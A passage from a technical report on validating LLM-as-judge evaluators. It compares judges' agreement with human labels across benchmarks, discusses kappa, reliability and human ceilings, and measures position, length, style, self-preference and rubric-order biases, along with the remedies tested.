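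| Judge | MT-Bench raw | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench raw | JudgeBench κ | RewardBench raw | RewardBench κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.956 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.956 | 0.875 | 0.943 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.664 | 0.283 | 0.892 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.812 | 0.606 | 0.940 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.667 | 0.309 | 0.883 | 0.745 |

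A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks.

Part of the reason is that the judges' scores on MT-Bench are very close. All 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and neighbours in the ranking are less than 0.01 apart on average. The study gives no confidence intervals for these values, but a rough calculation for 2,391 comparisons puts the sampling error at about ±0.03, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. On JudgeBench the kappas range more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 improve clearly from one generation to the next on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606) but hardly at all on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457).

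### Why raw agreement and kappa differ so much on MT-Bench

On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement is 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They reason that chance agreement is about 1/3 when the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) are equally common, so raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

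The formula gives a different result. With p_e = 1/3, a raw agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.78. The gap between the two measures is

p_o − κ = p_e × (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

which, for p_e = 1/3, is half the share of disagreements. Even for the judge with the lowest raw agreement, 0.788, that is only 11 points.

Ties can explain the rest. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties. The paper doesn't say explicitly whether kappa excludes them too, but it describes MT-Bench's labels as three-way, and the numbers are consistent only if kappa includes ties. If Gemini 3.1 Pro has a kappa of 0.511 and chance agreement is 1/3, its raw agreement with ties included must be about 67%, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

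If, instead, kappa also leaves out the ties, a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.511 only if chance agreement were 0.69. That would require about four-fifths of the winning answers to be in the same position, which doesn't fit a balanced set of labels.

On MT-Bench, alpha is lower than kappa for all 21 judges, which means the judges and the people used the three verdicts at different rates. That would happen if, for example, the judges called fewer ties. On RewardBench, where one answer is always better, alpha and kappa are identical to three decimal places. The kappa formula also works there. With p_e = 1/2, Claude Opus 4.6's raw agreement of 0.943 gives a kappa of 0.886, close to the reported 0.879.

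For Gemini 3.1 Pro, putting the ties back lowers agreement from 0.85 to about 0.67, which accounts for slightly more than half of the 34-point gap. Correcting for chance then lowers agreement to 0.51.

If people see no difference between many of the answers but the judge keeps picking a winner, a team comparing two prompts may adopt one that is no better. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa alongside raw agreement. The team should do so, calculate both from the same items, and state how it handled ties.

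A kappa of 0.51 is slightly above the agreement between two people. The two-person figures from 2023, 63% and 67% with ties, correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50. Ten of the 21 judges reach the lower of these, and the weakest judge is at 0.376. Most of the judges therefore agree with MT-Bench's voters roughly as well as the voters agree with one another. A better judge can't score much higher when the labels themselves conflict, which is probably why three generations of OpenAI models score about the same on this benchmark.

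### Agreement with correct answers

*JudgeBench* (2024) labels answers by whether they are correct, not by anyone's preference. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each. They checked the answers automatically, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Since the same model wrote both, a judge can't rely much on differences in style. A high kappa on JudgeBench shows that a judge can recognise correct answers, but not that it agrees with people.

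GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counted as correct only if GPT-4o picked the right answer both times. Both scores are more than double the 25% expected from tossing a coin each time, although Tan and colleagues describe them as barely better than guessing.

In the 2026 study, GPT-4o got 66.7% of the same 350 pairs right. Its score probably rose because the study used a different prompt and a more lenient rule, with one verdict per pair, so the rise isn't evidence that GPT-4o improved. Newer models do show progress since 2024, with Claude Opus 4.6 getting 95.6% right.

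Models seem to have become better judges largely because they became better at answering the questions themselves. Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions directly, and overall each model judged about as well as it answered, or somewhat better. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 64.6% correctly and judged 64.3% correctly. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but picked the correct program in only 64.3% of the coding pairs, so a model that can write a correct program may still miss a bug in another one.

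The researchers then made a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The new pairs were harder for other models too, but GPT-4o's score fell much less, from 56.6% to 53.9%. A model that gets a question right only some of the time will often fail to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the shop uses one model as both assistant and judge, the judge may be weakest on the questions that are hard for the assistant.

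### Which people the judge agrees with

A support agent and a customer may want different things from an answer about returns. If a shop validates its judge against one, the judge may not agree with the other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how large the difference can be.

The study uses SummEval, in which 16 systems each summarized the same 100 news articles, for a total of 1,600 summaries. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had the same instructions and scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, score the same summaries and used the probability-weighted score. All figures below are correlations, rounded to two decimals.

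| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge seems to work reasonably well when its verdicts are compared only with the experts' scores, but the same verdicts look useless when compared only with the crowdworkers' scores.

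Each crowdworker's scores correlated above 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they weren't clicking at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain its low correlation with the crowdworkers either. Narayanan also tested six sizes of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never got above 0.053.

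Narayanan measured how much of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores was explained by the system that wrote the summary and how much by the article it summarized. The system explained only about 1%, no more than expected by chance, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts' scores. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, well above the 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers were consistently reacting to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, which doesn't help identify the system that writes the best summaries.

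### Why correcting for noise does not reveal the problem

Researchers know that human labels contain errors, and they have a standard correction for them. They first estimate the panel's *reliability*, R, which is how closely its average scores would match those of a second panel of the same kind. If R₁ is the reliability of a single grader, the reliability of k graders is

R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

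They then divide the observed correlation by the square root of R. If the labels are noisy, R is low and the corrected correlation is much higher than the observed one.

For coherence, a single crowdworker has a reliability of 0.493, so five together have a reliability of 0.829. Dividing by the square root of that, 0.911, raises the judge's correlation only from 0.030 to 0.033, because there is little noise to correct. The crowd panel looks slightly more reliable than the expert panel, whose figure is 0.792.

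Reliability shows only that the members of a panel agree with each other. Suppose the shop asks five customers to rate its answers, and all five love the reply that promises 60 days. Their ratings are highly reliable but don't measure whether the reply matches the returns policy.

Narayanan suggests checking whether the panel's scores vary with the thing the team wants to compare. The shop could have its panel rate answers to the same 100 questions under the old prompt and the new one. If the scores depend on the question but not on the prompt, they can't help the team choose between the prompts. The prompts may be equally good, though, so the check works best with two prompts that the team already knows differ in quality. Passing the check doesn't prove that the panel can judge quality, since it might separate the two prompts by tone alone.

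The study doesn't show why the two panels differ, partly because they followed different procedures. The experts scored the summaries twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers scored them once, alone. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The 2021 SummEval paper had already reported that the two panels' scores were almost uncorrelated, and it used the experts' scores for its analysis.

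It is also hard to tell how common such splits are. Narayanan examined 13 datasets that could be used to validate judges, and only SummEval allowed this comparison for individual items. Many of the others have only one group of graders or have merged their labels into one.

### The human ceiling

When human labels are noisy, even a perfect judge can't match them exactly. The highest correlation it can be expected to reach is the square root of the labels' reliability, which is called the human ceiling.

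In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and a jury of three LLM judges rated the behaviour of 25 models on five traits. The judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings. For verbosity and deference, the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which puts the ceiling on that correlation at 0.56. The judges came close to the ceiling for verbosity, with a correlation of 0.53. For deference the correlation was 0.25, so noise in the human ratings explains only part of the shortfall. These estimates are rough because they rest on just 25 models, and the interval for deference runs from −0.21 to 0.59.

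A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 80% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 80% of the time. This is one way GPT-4 could have reached 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, where two people reached 81%. It could do so by making fewer idiosyncratic choices than individual voters, even if its taste was no better than theirs.

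In 2025 Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test, a formal way to decide whether a judge can stand in for a person. It needs a panel of at least three people. The researcher leaves out each person in turn and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person comes closer to the labels of the rest. The test gives the judge a small allowance because a judge costs less than a person, and the judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the panel.

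The SummEval figures allow a rough comparison of the same kind. On relevance, an expert's scores had a correlation of 0.595 with those of the other experts, and the judge's correlation with the panel was 0.594. On consistency, meaning whether the summary is faithful to the article, the correlations were 0.934 for the expert and 0.605 for the judge. The experts had an advantage because they had seen one another's scores. Still, this judge looks much closer to replacing an expert on relevance than on consistency, which is the quality most like the shop's criterion. Passing such a test also shows only that a judge agrees well enough with that particular panel. If all the panel's members misread the returns policy in the same way, a judge that misreads it too will do better on the test than one that reads it correctly.

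### Items with more than one defensible label

Sometimes people disagree because the rubric allows more than one answer. One example is the 30-day reply with the added condition that the shoes must be unworn. One employee might give it a 0 because it doesn't contradict the policy, while another might give it a 1 because it states the policy inaccurately. Each might accept the other's score as reasonable.

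Guerdan and colleagues call this *rating indeterminacy* in a 2025 paper on validating judges. They distinguish between forced choice, where graders give a single label, and a response set, where graders give every label they consider acceptable.

Suppose ten employees grade the reply, and all of them think that 0 and 1 are acceptable and 2 is wrong. When they have to choose one, six pick 0 and four pick 1, so the team records the majority label, 0. Raw agreement then counts a judge that answers 1 as wrong, although every employee would have accepted its verdict. It counts a judge that answers 2 as equally wrong. With response sets, the judge that answers 1 would be counted as right.

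The shop can't tell from single labels why its employees split six to four. The split would be the same if six employees accepted only 0 and four accepted only 1, but then the shop would have a policy dispute to settle. If a rubric leaves many cases open to more than one label, the team can end up choosing the judge that best guesses how people break ties. It takes less work to ask for all acceptable labels on a small sample first, and then either rewrite the rubric or accept any of those labels from the judge.

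### Where judges match people closely

The level of agreement an LLM judge must reach to match human agreement varies between studies. It is a kappa of about 0.5 on MT-Bench and about 0.8 in a more recent study.

That study, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can find formulas that fit scientific data. Judges decide whether a proposed formula respects known scientific constraints, how much of a hidden formula it recovers, and whether the model has reproduced a published formula from memory. The researchers compared each judge's verdicts on 135 items with the majority label of five experts. Kappa was 0.82 for the constraints, 0.84 (quadratically weighted) for the hidden formula and 0.77 for reproduction from memory. Each value fell within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

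The comparison slightly favours the judges, because a majority verdict from five people contains fewer mistakes than an individual expert's and is therefore easier to agree with. But kappas of around 0.8 are still high, and the judges weren't the largest models available: GPT-5.4-mini handled the first two tasks and GPT-4.1 the third.

The rubrics probably helped a great deal, because they left the judge little room to decide what "good" meant. For the scientific constraints, the researchers listed separate requirements for each problem based on published papers, had people check the items against those papers, and finalized the list before grading began. The judge could also run code to test how a formula behaved. For the hidden formula, the judge used a scale of five levels, each with a description, from an unrelated formula to the complete structure.

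Other new benchmarks use similar rubrics but offer weaker evidence of agreement with people. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots for behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment. Each of its 3,147 checks covers one stated requirement, such as whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI when a user treats it as a person. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.6, and replacing it with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed the ranking of the tested models. That is reassuring, but all three judges could still differ from people.

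*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks. Two experts broke complicated rules into single items with explicit conditions for passing and failing. The paper reports 95.9% agreement between two experts on the quality of the tasks and rubrics, but this figure does not cover the judge's verdicts. It also counts two ratings as agreeing if they are within one point of each other on a scale from 1 to 5. Both experts gave average ratings of about 4.5, and an expert who gave everything a 4 would agree with every 3, 4 and 5. A chance-corrected measure such as alpha would have been more informative.

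In the personality study, raters judged much vaguer qualities, such as boldness and deference, from a chatbot's replies, and agreement between individual people was modest. These studies differ too much in their tasks, graders and models to attribute the difference in agreement to the rubrics alone, but the pattern fits the shop's two possible criteria. Two employees applying "the answer must agree with the returns policy" will usually reach the same verdict because they can check the same document. They may disagree about whether "the answer is helpful" if they have never discussed what that means.

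Before testing any judge, the shop can check how well its own people agree by having two employees label the same 50 answers separately and calculating their kappa. If kappa is low, the team should review the answers the two disagreed about and fix the rubric first, because until then it has no clear standard for evaluating the judge.

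## Biases in judges' verdicts

A judge is biased when it consistently favours some feature of an answer, such as its position, length or formatting, even when the answers are equally good. For example, suppose the shop's assistant gives the same correct answer twice, once as a plain sentence and once under a bold heading with bullet points. If the judge keeps choosing the formatted version, it has a style bias.

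Random error has no consistent direction. If a judge picks the formatted answer on one run and the plain one on the next, averaging many runs will bring the result close to even. Averaging doesn't remove a bias, because a bias shifts the verdicts in the same direction on every run.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that separates random changes in a judge's verdicts from changes caused by irrelevant edits. It first runs the judge several times on unchanged items and counts how often the verdict changes. Then it makes edits that shouldn't matter, such as swapping two answers or rewording the judge's prompt, and counts again. On pairs of answers from web-search agents, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, changed at most 0.4% of its verdicts on repeats but 13.8% to 16.0% after the edits. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were about 5% and 10.5%, so noise could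 explain about half of Luna's changes after the edits but almost none of Gemma's.

These counts don't show which way a judge leans. For that, researchers need pairs where they know what an unbiased judge would do.

### Pairs that should end in a tie

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built such pairs from 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. The position pairs contain the same answer twice. The length pairs contain an answer and an expanded version meant to add no new facts. The style pairs give the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold text. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie.

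For each feature, the bias score is

b = P(judge picks the answer with the feature) − P(judge picks the other answer)

If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter one in 10, and calls 10 ties, its length bias is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. A score of 0 means the judge favours neither the longer nor the shorter answer overall, and a negative score means it favours the shorter one.

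Soumik tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025. Norman and colleagues tested the same five among 21 judges on ordinary MT-Bench answers, but measured position and length bias differently.

| Judge | Style, Soumik | Length, Soumik | Position, Norman and colleagues | Length, Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.125 | 0.0009 |
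| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.008 | 0.0035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.057 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.045 | 0.0031 |

On Soumik's own position pairs, no judge scored above 0.04. The two studies' results on position and length therefore seem to conflict, mostly because the studies used different kinds of pairs.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that responds only to the content will pick the same answer both times, so picking the same slot instead is a sign of position bias.

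Norman and colleagues measured how far the first-shown answer's share of wins was from one half. Across all 21 judges, the difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. When there are no ties, scores on Soumik's scale are twice as large, so a judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time scores 0.10 on Norman's scale and 0.20 on Soumik's. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, which would be about 0.25 on Soumik's scale, at least six times its score on identical answers.

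Identical answers are easy to judge because the matching text makes a tie obvious. When two answers differ but are about equally good, a tie is less obvious, and the order in which they appear can change the verdict. The studies also used different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

Another common measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the order of the answers is reversed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured it on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts. Four MiniMax models, among the stronger judges in the study, still changed 12% to 15%. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones had lower flip rates.

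Flip rates also depend on the questions. For the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested this way, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

A judge can flip often without favouring either position overall. Let f₁ be the share of pairs for which it picks the first-shown answer in both orders, and f₂ the share for which it picks the second-shown answer in both. Without ties,

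flip rate = f₁ + f₂

position bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2

If a judge picks whichever answer is shown first in both orders on 7% of pairs, and whichever is shown second in both orders on another 7%, its position bias is 0, but it still contradicts itself on 14% of pairs. A team that shows each pair once in random order will get a fair total on average, although some individual verdicts will depend on the order. To find these verdicts, the team has to run every pair in both orders.

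### Length bias

Length bias is a preference for longer answers when the extra text adds nothing useful. In Soumik's test, Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models favoured the longer answer, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance.

Soumik also cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was better. The judges chose it in 88% to 100% of cases, which shows that Claude and GPT-4o don't simply favour short answers. The result is less informative about the other three judges, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also pass.

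Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Llama 3.3 70B has the strongest length bias in Soumik's test but one of the lowest correlations in this one.

The correlation between answer length and a judge's verdicts can be a misleading measure of length bias, because length and quality are not independent in ordinary answers. Some long answers are more complete, while others ramble. If these cases roughly balance, a judge that uses length only to choose between equally good answers will show little correlation overall. An unbiased judge will show a positive correlation if the better answers happen to be longer.

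The correlations are also surprisingly small, given that chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 with 2,391 pairs. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising, because they used one prompt and one measure. Their result is weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

In Soumik's pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expanded answers, which averaged 178 words compared with 64 for the originals. Soumik did not check whether people found the expanded answers any better. If the added explanation helps some readers, part of Llama's +0.44 is a reasonable preference.

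Yang, Hou and Yang controlled the content more strictly by adding the same harmless string to answers. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. But a stock string is easy to recognise as filler, so a judge that ignores it might still reward fluent padding.

The shop can make a more realistic test from its own logs. It could take replies that an employee has marked as sound, add the kind of text its assistant tends to include, such as a sentence repeating the customer's question, and see whether the judge's scores rise.

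One remedy is a length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues proposed in 2024. A statistical model estimates how much the difference in length contributed to the verdicts, then calculates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This corrects the overall win rate but not the individual verdicts. It can also take away credit that a longer answer earned by being more complete.

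### Style bias

Style bias was the largest of the three biases for every judge in Soumik's test except Llama 3.3 70B, whose length bias was slightly larger. Style bias also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics questions, but on creative writing Gemini's style bias score was 0.25 and Claude's was 0.

Numbered steps can make a calculation easier to follow, so the judges might have been right to prefer them. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each picked the answer they would rather read in 30 of the pairs. One chose the markdown answer 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 70B 73%. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the two people.

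The check used only two people, who agreed with each other on just 53% of the pairs. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points, so the true human figure could be 70%. That would make Llama's preference look normal but still leave the Gemini models well above the human figure.

The two people also saw the headings and bullets rendered, whereas a judge receives the raw markdown. If the shop's chat window doesn't render markdown, customers will see stray asterisks and hash signs in answers that the judge may be rewarding.

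Soumik recommends removing the formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore it, but tested neither. Removing it is surer, because the judge can't respond to formatting it doesn't see, but doesn't suit tasks where the formatting matters, such as laying out a table. Soumik found that making the judge reason step by step before its verdict lowered style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both remained strongly biased.

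### When a judge prefers its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested it on news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they found that leading models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, and fine-tuning could strengthen both tendencies.

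A model acting as judge may also choose its own answer because that answer is better. If a model writes the better answer 90% of the time, an accurate judge built on it should choose that model's answer 90% of the time. A high rate of self-selection is therefore not enough to show bias.

Two studies compared judges' choices with an outside standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) estimated the quality of each answer from the verdicts of three uninvolved models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and looked for harmful cases, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer. These cases persisted particularly on items that the judge itself answered poorly.

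That pattern could also come from missing knowledge. Suppose the shop's judge has no access to the policy, and its model wrongly puts the return window at 60 days. The judge may choose its own "60 days" over a correct "30 days", but it would probably choose another model's "60 days" too, in which case who wrote the answer would make no difference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. Then they calculated

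Δ = s(own answer) − s(other model's answer)

where s is the probability that the judge gives to that answer when comparing it with the same better answer. Only a positive Δ is evidence of self-preference.

They reran four earlier experiments this way, covering 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judge was assessing another model's answer. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, Δ was negative for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For one set of articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a probability of 49.2%, which was 17.8 points lower than it gave to other models' inferior summaries. This result is based on only 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior.

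Some large biases remain despite the 89.6% average reduction. The averages for individual datasets include reductions of more than 100%, from judges whose Δ was negative, and these offset smaller reductions elsewhere. Qwen2.5-72B still gave its own wrong mathematics answers 20 points more than other models' wrong answers, and Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong general-knowledge answers 23.3 points more. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

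In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 models favored their own answers over other models' answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 questions on a scale of 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written entirely by other models.

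| Judge | Picks own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. A model could judge well and still be biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most strongly, but it was also the best at picking the better answer when the gap in quality was large.

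Many of the "equal" answers may not have been equal, though. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 on average, about twice the allowed gap. On deliberately difficult cases, the automatic labels of equal and unequal matched those of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

The baseline also can't fully separate self-preference from style bias. If a model writes bulleted lists and rewards them, it will choose its own answers more often than the baseline even if it can't recognise them as its own. The researchers also couldn't separate a preference for a model's own text from a preference for text by related models.

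The cause matters little to a team choosing between two assistants. If one of them runs on the same model as the judge, the judge may score it unfairly high or low. A judge from a third model family avoids this direct conflict, but the team still has to check it for style bias.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results after controlling for question difficulty, and self-preference tended to rise in Qwen models. Yang, Hu and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes raised self-preference slightly.

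Splitting the verdict into separate choices worked better. The judge chose which answer was more relevant, more accurate, deeper, more logical and clearer, and the answer that won most of these comparisons won overall. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. In the other three models, it fell by less than a fifth on average.

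### The halo effect between criteria

When a judge scores several criteria at once, its general impression of an answer can affect every score. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have studied it in human raters for a century. For example, a warm, well-written reply that gives the wrong deadline for returns might get a higher accuracy score than a blunt reply with the same mistake.

Good answers are often good in more than one way, so high scores on several criteria don't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses a statistical model to account for each essay's quality, each judge's strictness and each criterion's difficulty, then measures the halo effect as the correlation between criteria in the remaining variation in scores.

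Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria. When Sunkavalli compared judges with two human raters on the same essays and scoring scheme, no judge had a stronger halo effect than the more affected rater. An initial comparison had suggested that the judges' halo effect was at least as strong as people's, but it used trained people who had scored different essays in English. The evidence therefore doesn't show that judges are more prone to the halo effect than people.

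Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the halo effect by half. This supports Anthropic's advice to use a separate judge for each dimension. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main tests for the same reason. Telling the judge to treat each criterion independently within a single call avoids the extra calls, but *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that handle both images and text, found that scoring all the criteria together affected some models more than others.

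The essay study also found that judges differed widely in severity, meaning how strictly they score everything. Two judges whose scores correlated about equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale when grading the same essays. Correlation doesn't reveal this difference, so a strict judge with a good correlation may still fail too many essays if the pass mark is fixed. A judge's scores can be adjusted for severity, and Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the error that this adjustment can correct.

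### Position effects inside a rubric

The order in which a rubric lists its scores can affect a verdict even when there is only one answer to grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open models. It presented each five-level rubric in ten orders, so that every score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time.

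On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B picked the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. When prompts asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

The first score in the shop's rubric is 0, which means no conflict with the policy. A judge that favours the first option would give too many answers a 0 and miss wrong return windows. If the shop listed 2 first, the same judge would raise more false alarms. Reordering the scores could therefore change the measured error rate, even though their meanings stay the same.

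In one test with MAWILE, Hassell and colleagues rearranged the scoring criteria without changing their content. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 15.9% of its scores by more than one point out of ten, compared with 4.0% when it graded the same items again with the criteria in their original arrangement. One conversation's score dropped from 9.5 to 2.0.

When Xu and colleagues ranked several answers to the same prompt by score, changing the order of the rubric also changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging scores over several orders improved agreement with people mainly for judges with a strong bias. Three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did, and five gave about 85%.

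For five of the six judges, the effect was weakest on scales with three or five levels, and it tended to be strongest on scales with two or nine. A team that uses yes/no verdicts should therefore test both orders of the labels.

### What the remedies gained

Soumik also tested whether common remedies make judges agree more with people, using 400 MT-Bench comparisons. In the order swap, the judge saw each pair in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. The rubric had five criteria, and the reasoning prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The last column combines all three remedies. The figures are raw agreement with human labels, including ties.

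| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Both gains remained significant after Soumik corrected for testing 20 combinations of judge and remedy, but Llama's 4.5-point gain did not. No remedy raised GPT-4o's agreement by more than 1.5 points or Gemini 2.5 Pro's by more than 0.7, and the combined method slightly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's. With 400 comparisons, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least four or five points or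 so, so these small changes may be noise.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method agreed with people more often than any other setup and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 15 times as much. With any judge, the method needs two calls per pair instead of one.

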